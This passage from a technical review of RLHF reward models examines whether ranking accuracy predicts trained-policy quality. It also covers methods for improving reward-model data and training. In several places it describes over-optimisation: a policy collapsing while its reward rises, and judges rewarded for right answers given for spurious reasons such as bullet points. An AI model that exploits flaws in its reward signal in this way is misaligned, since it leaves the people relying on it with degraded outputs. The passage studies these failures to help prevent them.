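This requires at least four labels per pair, but five are much better. In the earlier example, where two labellers agree on 73% of pairs, four labellers will be unanimous on 50% if all pairs are equally hard, and on 53% if the pairs are a mixture of clear cases and coin tosses. With five labellers, the figures are 42% and 49%. The sampling error for 1,000 pairs is about 1.6 points, so the gap between the two cases would be barely detectable with four labels but easy to detect with five.

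Developers could then compare the reward model's accuracy with the estimated ceiling, and separately check the pairs on which all five labellers agreed, where errors are least likely to be due to noise. Having experts or fact-checkers review a smaller sample would help show whether the labellers themselves were wrong. With 1,000 pairs, the main test would take 5,000 judgements.

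## 2024 to 2026: whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

Measuring a reward model's accuracy takes much less work than training a policy with it and judging the result. But accuracy is a useful substitute only if more accurate reward models usually lead to better policies, as *Llama 2* assumed. Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra questioned this assumption in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), arguing that the stages of RLHF have different objectives, so progress on one need not carry over to the others. The reward model learns to predict labels on stored pairs of responses, while the policy learns to earn high scores for its own responses. Evaluators then judge the policy by a third measure, such as a benchmark.

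In the simple model of regressional Goodhart, where the score is the true reward plus independent noise, progress would carry over exactly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* shows that accuracy then determines how much of any rise in the score is real. The paper solves its equations numerically, but they reduce to a short formula:

real share of the gain = cos²(180° × (1 − accuracy))

| Ranking accuracy | Real share of the gain in score |
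|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

The experiments below show how far real reward models depart from this pattern. If they followed it, a developer would need to know only a reward model's accuracy, and raising that accuracy from 70% to 80% would nearly double the benefit of the same training.

### Evidence for a useful link

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RLHF algorithm, to train policies against four public reward models of about 7 billion parameters each. They measured the reward models' accuracy on HH-RLHF pairs for which GPT-4 chose the same response in at least three of four judgements. They rated the trained policies with automatic reward scores, where higher is better.

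| Reward model | Accuracy, helpfulness | Accuracy, mixed test | Policy's score, helpfulness | Policy's score, mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 25.4% | 46.3% | −8.6 | −8.5 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.0% | 70.2% | −8.2 | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 71.4% | 72.0% | −7.2 | −7.7 |
| Starling-7B | 79.5% | 78.2% | −7.5 | −7.5 |

More accurate reward models always produced better policies on the mixed test and on harmlessness. On helpfulness, the policy trained with the Pythia reward model beat the one trained with Starling, although Pythia was 8 points less accurate.

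Accuracy predicted the order of the policies better than the size of the gaps between their scores. Beaver got three quarters of the helpfulness pairs wrong, yet its policy scored only 0.4 below Ziya's. Pythia was barely more accurate than Ziya, but its policy scored a full point higher. The four reward models also differed in training data as well as accuracy. The experiment is decent evidence that a bad reward model gives a worse policy than a good one, but it provides little evidence about the effect of small differences in accuracy.

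The best evidence from human ratings comes from Frick and colleagues, who trained nine policies to validate their benchmark, PPE. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored all the responses with nine reward models. For each reward model, they used the top-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen response and picked the rejected one at random from the ranking. They then trained a policy on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones without using a reward score during training.

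Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the anonymous policies and a few untrained models. The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest rating, 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B had the lowest, 1172. On the Arena's scale, that gap means the better policy would win about 56% of votes between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original Llama model they were trained from, which scored 1178, but these differences are within the margin of error.

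Of the measures Frick and colleagues tried, a reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted its policy's rating. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the ratings. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings among these nine models, which the researchers had picked partly for doing well on RewardBench.

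With only nine models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on many categories of prompt, so the highest correlation is probably an overestimate. A single model can change the result substantially. For questions with checkable answers, the correlation between accuracy and the policies' ratings, calculated from the published averages, falls from about 0.60 to 0.33 when Athene-RM-70B is left out.

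Malik and colleagues had far more data for best-of-n sampling. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven evaluations, covering maths, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. Scores on the maths section predicted results on maths and code especially well.

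Best-of-n sampling and Frick's version of DPO use only the order in which a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. Ranking accuracy measures that order directly, so it should predict the results of these methods better than the results of reinforcement learning, which also depends on the size of the scores.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Malik and colleagues found a much weaker link when they trained policies with PPO. They used 17 reward models and started each run from the same policy, which averaged 54.1 across nine evaluations. A policy trained with DPO on the same preference data as some of the reward models averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models led to worse results, but once a reward model scored about 50% on RewardBench 2, its policy did about as well as the DPO one. Reward models that scored 49.8% and 68.5% gave similar policies, even though those scores correspond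 to roughly 75% and 87% accuracy on pairs by the four-way formula used earlier, a difference one would expect to affect the policies.

The researchers report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, chosen across several settings. A careful developer would use PPO this way, but it hides any damage from training too long. Two reward models may look equally good in the results even if training with one of them ruined the policy soon after the checkpoint.

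The plateau also disappeared when the reward model and the policy had different origins. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies because they were built from a different version of Llama than the policy. Results also fell when the reward model and the policy trained on different sets of prompts. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Other benchmarks also missed the problem, though they still predicted best-of-n results well.

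*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* removed most of these differences. The researchers built ten reward models from the same Llama model and the same data, but flipped a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain in true reward from optimizing the proxy as a share of the gain from optimizing the true reward directly. The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

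The paper calls this link weak, which seems harsh for correlations of that size. The spread around the trend is stronger evidence, since proxies with similar accuracy could produce very different policies. When one reward model was used as the truth, quality hardly fell however many responses the proxies chose from, but with another, quality clearly declined under nearly every proxy, including proxies with similar accuracy. The noise formula above cannot produce such a decline. Reward models that differ only in how many random labels they were trained on are more alike than those a developer would normally choose between, so the experiment may understate how often accuracy is misleading.

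Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave the problem a name in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), subtitled "when better reward models don't yield better language models". The most striking case since then involves two generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing between responses. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a larger model specialised for judging:

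| Test set | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |

They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same way, and both policies earned steadily more reward. The one trained with Qwen3-14B improved from 53.9 to 59.1 on an average of eight evaluations, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed during training. This collapse despite rising reward was over-optimisation, and the accuracies had not predicted it.

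Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the written judgements. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a bad presentation, and the judge should pick the kinder answer because it is kind. If it picks that answer for its bullet points instead, the judgement is "spuriously correct". On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The explanation is plausible, because a judge that chooses the right answer for its bullet points could teach a policy to write bullet points.

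They then counted a choice as correct only if the reasons matched as well. Across seven judges, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, while ordinary accuracy managed only 0.22 to 0.38. But the low figures for accuracy come mostly from RRM-32B. The correlations without it, calculated from the published results, are much higher:

| Test set | Accuracy and policy quality, all seven judges | Without RRM-32B |
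|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 |

Accuracy ranked the other six judges fairly well but did not predict the seventh's very poor result. Six judges, all built from two Qwen models, are too few to show more than that. The stricter score also needs independent tests, because Gemini-3-Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, and because the researchers had trained two of the seven judges to do well on this kind of check.

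### Scores too close together to learn from

Accuracy does not measure the size of the gap between two scores, but reinforcement learning depends on that size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* showed that a policy learns slowly when its responses to a prompt all get nearly the same score, even if the reward model ranks them correctly. Reward variance measures this spread as the average squared difference between a response's score and the policy's average score for that prompt.

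In an invented example, a policy answers a prompt with the worst of three responses 50% of the time, the middle one 30% of the time and the best one 20% of the time. Their true quality is 0, 0.5 and 1, so the policy starts with an average quality of 0.35. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the right order. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, which puts the middle response above the best.

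In an idealised version of policy-gradient training, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, that determines its probability. At each step,

change in logit = step size × probability × (score − policy's average score).

This rule gives the speed at which true quality starts to rise:

| | Scores 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | Scores 0, 1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
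| Reward variance | 0.00006 | 0.23 |
| Initial rate of improvement | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| Initial rate after dividing by the standard deviation | 0.127 | 0.125 |
| Response that very long training favours | Best | Middle |

The less accurate reward model improves the policy about 60 times faster at first. With unlimited training, the more accurate one would produce a better policy, but developers stop after a fixed number of steps and may well stop before the more accurate model has noticeably improved the policy.

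A KL penalty makes the difference permanent. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy under the exp(r/β) rule raises average quality from 0.35 to only 0.38 with the accurate scores, but to 0.60 with the inaccurate ones, because the penalty outweighs the 0.01 differences between the accurate scores.

Developers can fix the problem in this example by rescaling the scores. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, do this by subtracting the average score for each prompt and dividing by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Training with the accurate reward model is then as fast as training with the other, and still ends up at the best response. So low variance is a serious problem for training methods that use raw scores, but much less of one for methods that normalise them for each prompt.

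Normalisation helps a prompt whose scores are unusually close together if the scores are divided separately for each prompt, but not if one number is used for the whole batch. Per-prompt normalisation also enlarges errors along with real differences. If two equally good responses score 0.500 and 0.501 because of noise, normalisation turns the scores into −1 and +1, and the policy learns to prefer the second response for no good reason. A reward model's mistakes on near ties therefore do more harm than they would with raw scores.

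Variance also depends on the policy. If the policy in the example wrote the worst response 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the variance of the scores 0, 1 and 0.9 would fall from 0.23 to 0.018. The reward model would not have changed, so its accuracy on a fixed test set would be the same for both policies.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Even with well-spread scores, some mistakes matter much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of idealised training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* to work out which ones do harm. They found that a wrong score can sometimes make a policy improve faster than the true reward would.

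| Error in the score | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write the bad response |
| A bad response that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| A response gets the wrong score, but still one below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless the response is among the best |
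| A response that the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre response that the policy often writes gets a low score | Can be helpful |

The helpful case follows from the logit rule. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and the policy writes it 1% of the time. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and appears 30% of the time, and 69 bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 69%. The policy's average reward is −0.44. The best response's logit then grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, while the mediocre one's grows at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The mediocre response comes to dominate, and the best response becomes less likely at first.

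Once the policy writes the mediocre response nearly every time, its average score is close to 0.8. The best response then has an advantage of only 0.2 and rarely appears, so training becomes very slow. If the reward model had wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the best response would have gained probability from the start. Under ranking accuracy, every pair that compares the mediocre response with the best of the bad responses would then count as an error, because the mediocre response would no longer score higher.

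Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. If p is the best response's initial probability, training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the true scores, and at most on the order of p^(−1) with the mediocre response marked down. The difference between these bounds grows without limit as p shrinks, but their ratio grows slowly. Ignoring constants, the ratio is only about 3 when p is one in a million. The real slowdown may be larger, since these are only bounds.

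More importantly, the guarantee about rare responses holds only up to a chosen training time T. Errors on a set of rare responses will barely change the policy up to that time if the set's initial probability is small enough, but the required probability shrinks exponentially as T grows. In one simple version, keeping the policies trained with and without the errors within 1% of each other requires an initial probability below about 5 in 10 million for T = 1, and below about 2 in 100 billion for T = 2. With enough training, an error that was harmless early on can cause over-optimisation.

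The theory also makes strong simplifications. It considers a single prompt, uses a simple linear model of the policy instead of a neural network, and assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. The main theorem further assumes that responses share no features, so making one more likely does not directly raise the logit of any other. In a real language model, learning to write a decent answer often helps it write an excellent one. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre response need not hinder the policy from reaching the best one if the two have similar features, but that the policy may never reach the best one if their features are opposed.

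They tested the idea on the language model Qwen3-1.7B, with rewards from simple rules instead of a reward model. Each response had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the half-point version sometimes taught the policy only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing version taught it both. But in other runs with one easy constraint, the half-point version worked quickly and the all-or-nothing version failed. So rewarding each constraint separately can leave a policy satisfying only the easy one, but knowing which constraint is easier is not enough to reliably predict when this will happen.

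### Counting only the errors that might hurt

Nobody can sort a real reward model's errors into these categories, because that would require the true reward. Shang and colleagues therefore designed a rough substitute, harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't penalize errors that are unlikely to do damage. They estimate the average score the reward model gives the policy's own responses to a prompt, and count a pair as correct if the rejected response scores below either the chosen response or that average.

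Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3, and the policy's average reward is 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training will make both responses less likely.

Harm-aware accuracy doesn't penalize a reward model for scoring an excellent chosen response below the policy's average, even though this is a serious mistake. And if all the responses in a test set come from models much weaker than the policy, a reward model could score every one of them below that average and get 100% without ordering any pair correctly. The test responses therefore need to be about as good as the policy's.

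To test whether harm-aware accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model, the researchers trained each of four small language models three times with each of 13 reward models. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth for both labelling the test pairs and judging the trained policies. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated more strongly with the policies' improvement than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the best harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. These results held with a different set of prompts, with another reward model as the ground truth, and with a GPT model judging the policies. Giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to generate did not consistently help.

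But even the improved correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that accuracy poorly predicts the quality of the trained model. The accuracies came from the same prompts that the policies trained on, the same ground truth defined both accuracy and success, and the 13 reward models covered a wide range of benchmark scores. Unusual test pairs, disagreement between labels and a narrow range of quality therefore can't explain the weak correlation. Training with GRPO, which normalises scores, gave similar results, so the scale of the scores is probably not the whole explanation either.

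The sample had only 13 reward models, though, so a measured correlation of 0.4 could reflect a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8. The four policies had at most 3 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently.

### When accuracy is informative

Accuracy seems to predict the policy's results better when the test prompts are closer to the policy's training prompts. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted their results markedly less well than accuracy on examples from the training set did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found the same pattern within one benchmark. For best-of-n sampling on maths prompts, accuracy on maths pairs correlated with the policy's results at 0.61, while accuracy on any other category correlated at 0.34 or less. Frick's relatively strong result also fits, because most of his training prompts came from the same pool of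 Chatbot Arena conversations as the test votes, and Arena users judged the final policies.

For PPO, a reward model's accuracy predicted the policy's results poorly even when both were measured on the same kind of prompt. Accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on maths. Training on one kind of prompt changes how a policy answers other kinds, so a reward model's faults on chat could affect the policy's maths results.

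It is less clear that developers need test responses from the policy itself. When the researchers replaced RewardBench's responses with ones written by the policy's starting model, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-n had a middling chosen response and a poor rejected one, while those for PPO had a chosen response near the top and a rejected one in the middle. This fits the earlier objection to focusing on clear wins, that few pairs differ clearly once a policy is good.

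Testing five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and results, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These increases are smaller than the uncertainty in the two-response figures. Comparing five responses also takes more labels than comparing two. When the researchers fixed the number of human comparisons, extra responses still helped for best-of-n, though with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant benefit for PPO.

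Malik and colleagues saw high-scoring reward models fail with a policy from a different lineage. They therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of the top leaderboard model to their own starting model, rather than download that model.

Accuracy separates bad reward models from good ones much better than it separates good ones from each other. The reason is partly statistical. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.87 with results across a broad collection of reward models, as in Malik's best-of-n experiment. If a developer considers only models whose accuracies are a third as spread out, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation falls to about 0.5. A reward model with 55% accuracy is almost certainly a worse choice than one with 80%, but for choosing between models at 84% and 86%, a short training run with each would be a better guide than the two-point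 difference.

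## 2024 to 2026: attempts to make reward models more accurate

Most remedies address mainly one of the three gaps between the intended objective and the policy. Careful annotation narrows the labelling gap. More data, training methods that tolerate wrong labels, and reward models that write out their reasoning address the fitting gap. KL penalties and ensembles of reward models mostly limit damage from the shift gap, so they do little to reduce under-alignment.

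### Checking and relabelling public data

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argued that poor preference data was holding back openly released reward models. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. New loss functions had not helped much either, at least for reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, where every version with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original.

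The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and improved the labels in two stages. The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. Annotators check a small set of pairs, following a written guideline for each one. They must look facts up with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They may consult AI models, but the final judgement is theirs.
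2. The researchers train a reward model on pairs labelled by AI and test it on the pairs people have checked.
3. For each checked pair, they retrieve similar unchecked ones. They take up to eight if the reward model got the pair wrong, and fewer the more confidently it was right (four at 55% confidence, one at 90%).
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the researchers combine their verdicts.

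This produced about a million pairs. The second stage involved no people. The best reward model so far and another trained only on human-checked pairs determined which of the remaining pairs to keep and which language models should relabel. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

| Test | Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter model | New 8-billion-parameter model (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1% | 93.7% |
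| RewardBench 2 | 71.8% | 78.2% |
| PPE human votes | 62.2% | 70.6% |
| RM-Bench | 64.7% | 82.6% |
| Average of seven tests | 69.1% | 79.3% |

The gain was large on RM-Bench, which penalises a bias towards elaborate style, and almost absent on RewardBench, where the old model had little room to improve. Both models used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss but started from different language models, so the gain can't be attributed to the data alone. But the smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9%, about the same as Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter model, which is hard to explain without better data.

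The second stage tends to keep labels that existing models agree with, so it would not remove a bias that all those models share. Public benchmarks also don't measure how far U fell on new pairs from the 40 sources.

### Fifteen million votes

In the summarisation experiments of 2020, doubling the data added only about one percentage point of accuracy. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scale on a dataset more than 200 times larger. They took 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. They trained networks of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using each pair once.

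The source of the forum votes affected accuracy even when the number of training pairs and the size of the network were fixed. With 800,000 pairs from each forum and the same 7-billion-parameter network, the reward model trained on StackExchange matched 62.8% of PPE's human votes, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. A model trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board matched 62.9%.

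With more training data, the loss fell steadily for networks of every size on tests where the rejected answer contained a planted error or missed the point of the question. On questions with checkable answers, larger networks improved on more of the tests than smaller ones did. There was no clear trend on tests of people's or AI models' subjective preferences.

Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains the missing trend. Their larger models were more neutral about length and formatting, while some of the test labels favoured long, rich answers. If that's right, the reward models were improving, but the test labels hid it. Alternatively, StackExchange voters may want different things from the people who labelled the tests, in which case more votes would not help.

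Forum votes were more clearly useful as preparation for further training. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples, many test scores were more than 5% higher than when training started from scratch. The gains were larger when the preference dataset was small, and exceeded 10% on some tests.

### Sending people the disagreements

A developer who can afford only a few thousand new labels has to decide which responses people should judge. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu and colleagues (a different group from Skywork's) choose responses on which the reward model and the base policy, the model before reinforcement learning, disagree most. Their method has five steps:

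1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the base policy. The main experiments used eight.
2. Rank the responses by reward score and again by the probability that the base policy gives them. Count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. The result runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.
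3. If the result is below a chosen threshold, put both measures on a common scale and calculate each response's conflict score, which is the absolute difference between (reward − average reward) / standard deviation and (log-probability − average log-probability) / standard deviation.
4. If the average conflict score for the prompt exceeds a second threshold, send all its responses for labelling. If there are more than the budget allows, start with the highest scores.
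5. Fine-tune the reward model on the new labels, then train the policy against it. Repeat if there is budget left.

Suppose four responses have rewards of 3, 1, −1 and −3 and log-probabilities of −40, −30, −20 and −10. The two rankings are exactly reversed, so step 2 gives −1. The conflict scores are 2.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 2.7. Their average is 1.8, which is above every threshold in the table below.

When the reward model and the policy conflict, the reward model may have learned something the policy hasn't, or it may be overrating a bad response. The new labels are supposed to show which is the case.

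In the helpfulness experiment, the reward model and the base policy were each trained on a different 30% of the HH-RLHF data. The table gives the trained policy's score from a stronger reward model, used as the ground truth. Without new labels, the policy scored −2.32.

| Conflict threshold | Same number of random responses | High-conflict responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
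| 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

Choosing responses by conflict clearly beat choosing them at random. Liu and colleagues also conclude that more extreme conflicts are more valuable, because the highest threshold selects the fewest responses and gives the best result. The results for random selection weaken that conclusion, because choosing fewer responses at random also gave better policies, and the extremity of the conflicts cannot explain that.

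The new labels came from the stronger reward model or from GPT-4o, so nobody has yet shown that the method works with human labellers, who make mistakes. It also can't find errors that the reward model and the policy share. If both favour a flattering answer, the conflict score is low and no person reviews the answer. Developers often build both from the same language model, which makes shared errors more likely.

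Length may also distort the selection. Each extra word usually lowers a response's total log-probability, so a reward model that gives long answers higher scores will often conflict with the base policy, whether or not those scores are accurate.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Developers can also keep the labels they have and allow for errors during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from a simple model in which each label has a probability η of being the wrong way round. If a share p of people truly prefer A, the share of labels favouring A is

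(1 − η) × p + η × (1 − p).

Ordinary training fits the scores to this distorted share. The corrected loss fits them to p instead. With Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected), it is

loss = −log [ (exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1) ], where a = η / (1 − η).

Setting η to zero gives the ordinary loss. Christiano and colleagues had already used an equivalent correction in 2017. They allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, which corresponds to η = 5% because a random answer is wrong half the time.

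The correction matters most when the reward model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one. If η is 20% and the gap is 5 points, the slope of the ordinary loss is 0.99, so the pair has nearly the maximum influence on training. The slope of the corrected loss is 0.02, so the pair has almost no influence. This helps if the label is wrong. But if the label is right and the reward model is confidently wrong, as Singhal and colleagues' models were about many long answers, training on the pair does little to correct the error.

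The true η is unknown, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. They prove that setting it too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that one response in every pair is certainly better, and real preferences are often divided. If 70% of people prefer A and the labels contain no errors, a setting of η = 20% makes the reward model estimate that 83% prefer A. It would treat any majority of 80% or more as unanimous. The reward model would still rank the responses in the same order, but it would distort the sizes of the score differences, which reinforcement learning uses.

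To test the loss, the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 20 responses and had GPT-5 compare the choice with the starting model's default answer. They also flipped some labels on purpose. These are the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Extra labels flipped | Helpfulness, ordinary loss | Helpfulness, corrected | Reddit summaries, ordinary loss | Reddit summaries, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
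| 0% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 78.3% | 78.9% | 76.4% | 83.2% |
| 40% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.5% |

The gains on the original labels were small, though Qwen3-8B gained 10 points on UltraFeedback. Random label flips would not change the ranking of responses if the data were unlimited, so the correction probably helps by stopping the network from memorising wrong labels in a limited dataset. It cannot correct a pair on which most labellers choose the worse response, because it assumes that η is below one half.

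Errors are also more common on some examples than others. The method that Pan and colleagues call SelectiveRM handles this without estimating an error rate for each example. It uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost. The cost of matching a labelled response to one of the reward model's predictions is

(distance in meaning between the two responses)² + (mismatch between the label and the predicted score).

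At each training step, the method finds the matching with the least total mismatch, but it only has to match a share κ of the data. If nine of ten nearly identical responses are labelled "safe" and one is labelled "unsafe", the odd one matches poorly, so the method leaves it out of that step. Developers still need a rough estimate of the overall labelling error rate, because κ works best at about one minus that rate.

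Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and trained a small network on the frozen internal representations of an existing reward model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average squared error against clean test labels was 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training and 0.062 for the best earlier method. Policies trained on the resulting rewards improved only modestly. With Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

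SelectiveRM relies on the majority label among similar responses. If most labellers reward confident mistakes, the method treats the few accurate labels as outliers and discards them. The researchers acknowledge that errors that resemble a consistent preference could cause the method to fail.

### A few human labels and many AI labels

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small set of human labels and a large set from a language model, which may have its own biases. The language model also labels the human-labelled examples, which shows how its labels differ from people's. Earlier methods used this overlap to remove the bias entirely, but the small number of human labels limited how precise the correction could be. *ABC-Align* leaves some of the bias in place to make the training signal steadier.

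The ideal weight on the human correction, when AI labels are plentiful, is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the bias that AI labels introduce into a training update, n is the number of human-labelled examples in the batch, and S measures the random variation in the human signal that the AI labels can't account for. With B = 0.1, S = 1 and n = 100, the weight is 0.5. With 10,000 human labels it is 0.99, so the correction is almost complete. If the AI labels have no bias, the weight is zero. The method estimates suitable weights as training proceeds.

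Frankel and colleagues report that ABC-Align outperforms earlier methods of this kind when human labels are scarce, in experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters. It treats the human labels as correct, so it would reproduce any error that people share.

### Judges that explain their choices

Generative reward models change the form of the reward model as well as its data. They write an analysis before choosing a response, so they can check a calculation or detect a missed instruction.

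How much generative reward models improve on conventional ones depends on the test. In Skywork's comparison, the generative model J1-Llama-70B scored 82.7% on RM-Bench, and Skywork's new conventional model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.6%. On PPE's human votes, J1-Llama-70B scored 66.3% and the Skywork model 70.6%. Taking the majority of 32 written judgements raised J1-Llama-70B's score on the votes only to 67.0%. At least on human preferences, better data evidently helped the small conventional model more than written reasoning helped the much larger one.

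Developers usually train these judges with reinforcement learning and reward them for naming the right response, whatever reasons they give. A judge can then learn to pick the right answer for its bullet points. R-Align, the training method that Lai and colleagues propose, rewards the judge only if its reasons are right too:

1. Gemini-3-Pro writes a reference explanation for each training pair. It either knows the correct label in advance or summarises the reviews of several human annotators.
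2. The judge being trained writes its own analysis and names a winner.
3. A third model picks out the decisive points in the reference, such as a factual error, and checks whether the judge's analysis identifies them.
4. The judge earns a reward of 1 if both its choice and its reasons pass, and 0 otherwise.

The table compares three versions of a 14-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The last column gives the average score, over eight evaluations, of a policy trained with each judge. The policy scored 53.9 before this training.

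| Training of the judge | Accuracy | Correct choices with mismatched reasons | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Reward for the right choice only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training that rewarded only the reward model's choice made its reasons worse. R-Align improved the reasons a lot, but it was less than a point more accurate than choice-only training, and the two methods tied at 65.7% on PPE's human votes. The policy's improvement therefore probably has little to do with under-alignment as measured by ranking accuracy. On familiar pairs, the kind answer may also have tidy bullet points, so a reward model that prefers either trait makes the same choice. As training changes the policy's responses, they can have one trait without the other, and the reward model's choice then depends on which trait it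 prefers.

The method depends on AI-written explanations for most of its data. Two people can also prefer the same answer for different, equally good reasons, and a judge might learn to write approved reasons that had no influence on its choice.

A written rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, so judges have the criteria before they judge. Skywork's guideline for each pair is close to a rubric. Liu and colleagues credit their annotation protocol with part of their gains, but the protocol also included fact-checking and running code, so it is unclear how much the guidelines contributed. In the earlier test of personal preferences, Gemini 3 Flash improved greatly once it had the list of what each user wanted. That is weak evidence of how well rubrics work in ordinary use, because Gemini 3 Flash had written the responses from those same lists.

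### KL penalties and ensembles

A KL penalty holds the policy close to its starting model, but it contains no information about which response is better. Under the exp(r/β) rule, the ideal policy satisfies

odds of B over A = starting odds × exp( (r(B) − r(A)) / β ).

If A is better but the reward model scores B higher, the exponent is positive for every β, so training always moves the policy towards B. In the earlier example of a 1-point error between two equally likely responses, raising β from 1 to 10 cuts the ratio of B to A from 2.7 to 1.1, but B remains more likely. A stronger penalty shrinks the shift towards B, but it also shrinks the improvement on every pair that the reward model ranks correctly.

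An ensemble can correct some of a reward model's errors by adding information from other reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement (λ times the variance).

Suppose four models give a bad response 1 point and the fifth gives it 11. The average is 3, so one faulty model can make the response look good. Using the lowest score gives 1, and subtracting the disagreement penalty from the average, with λ = 0.5, gives −5.

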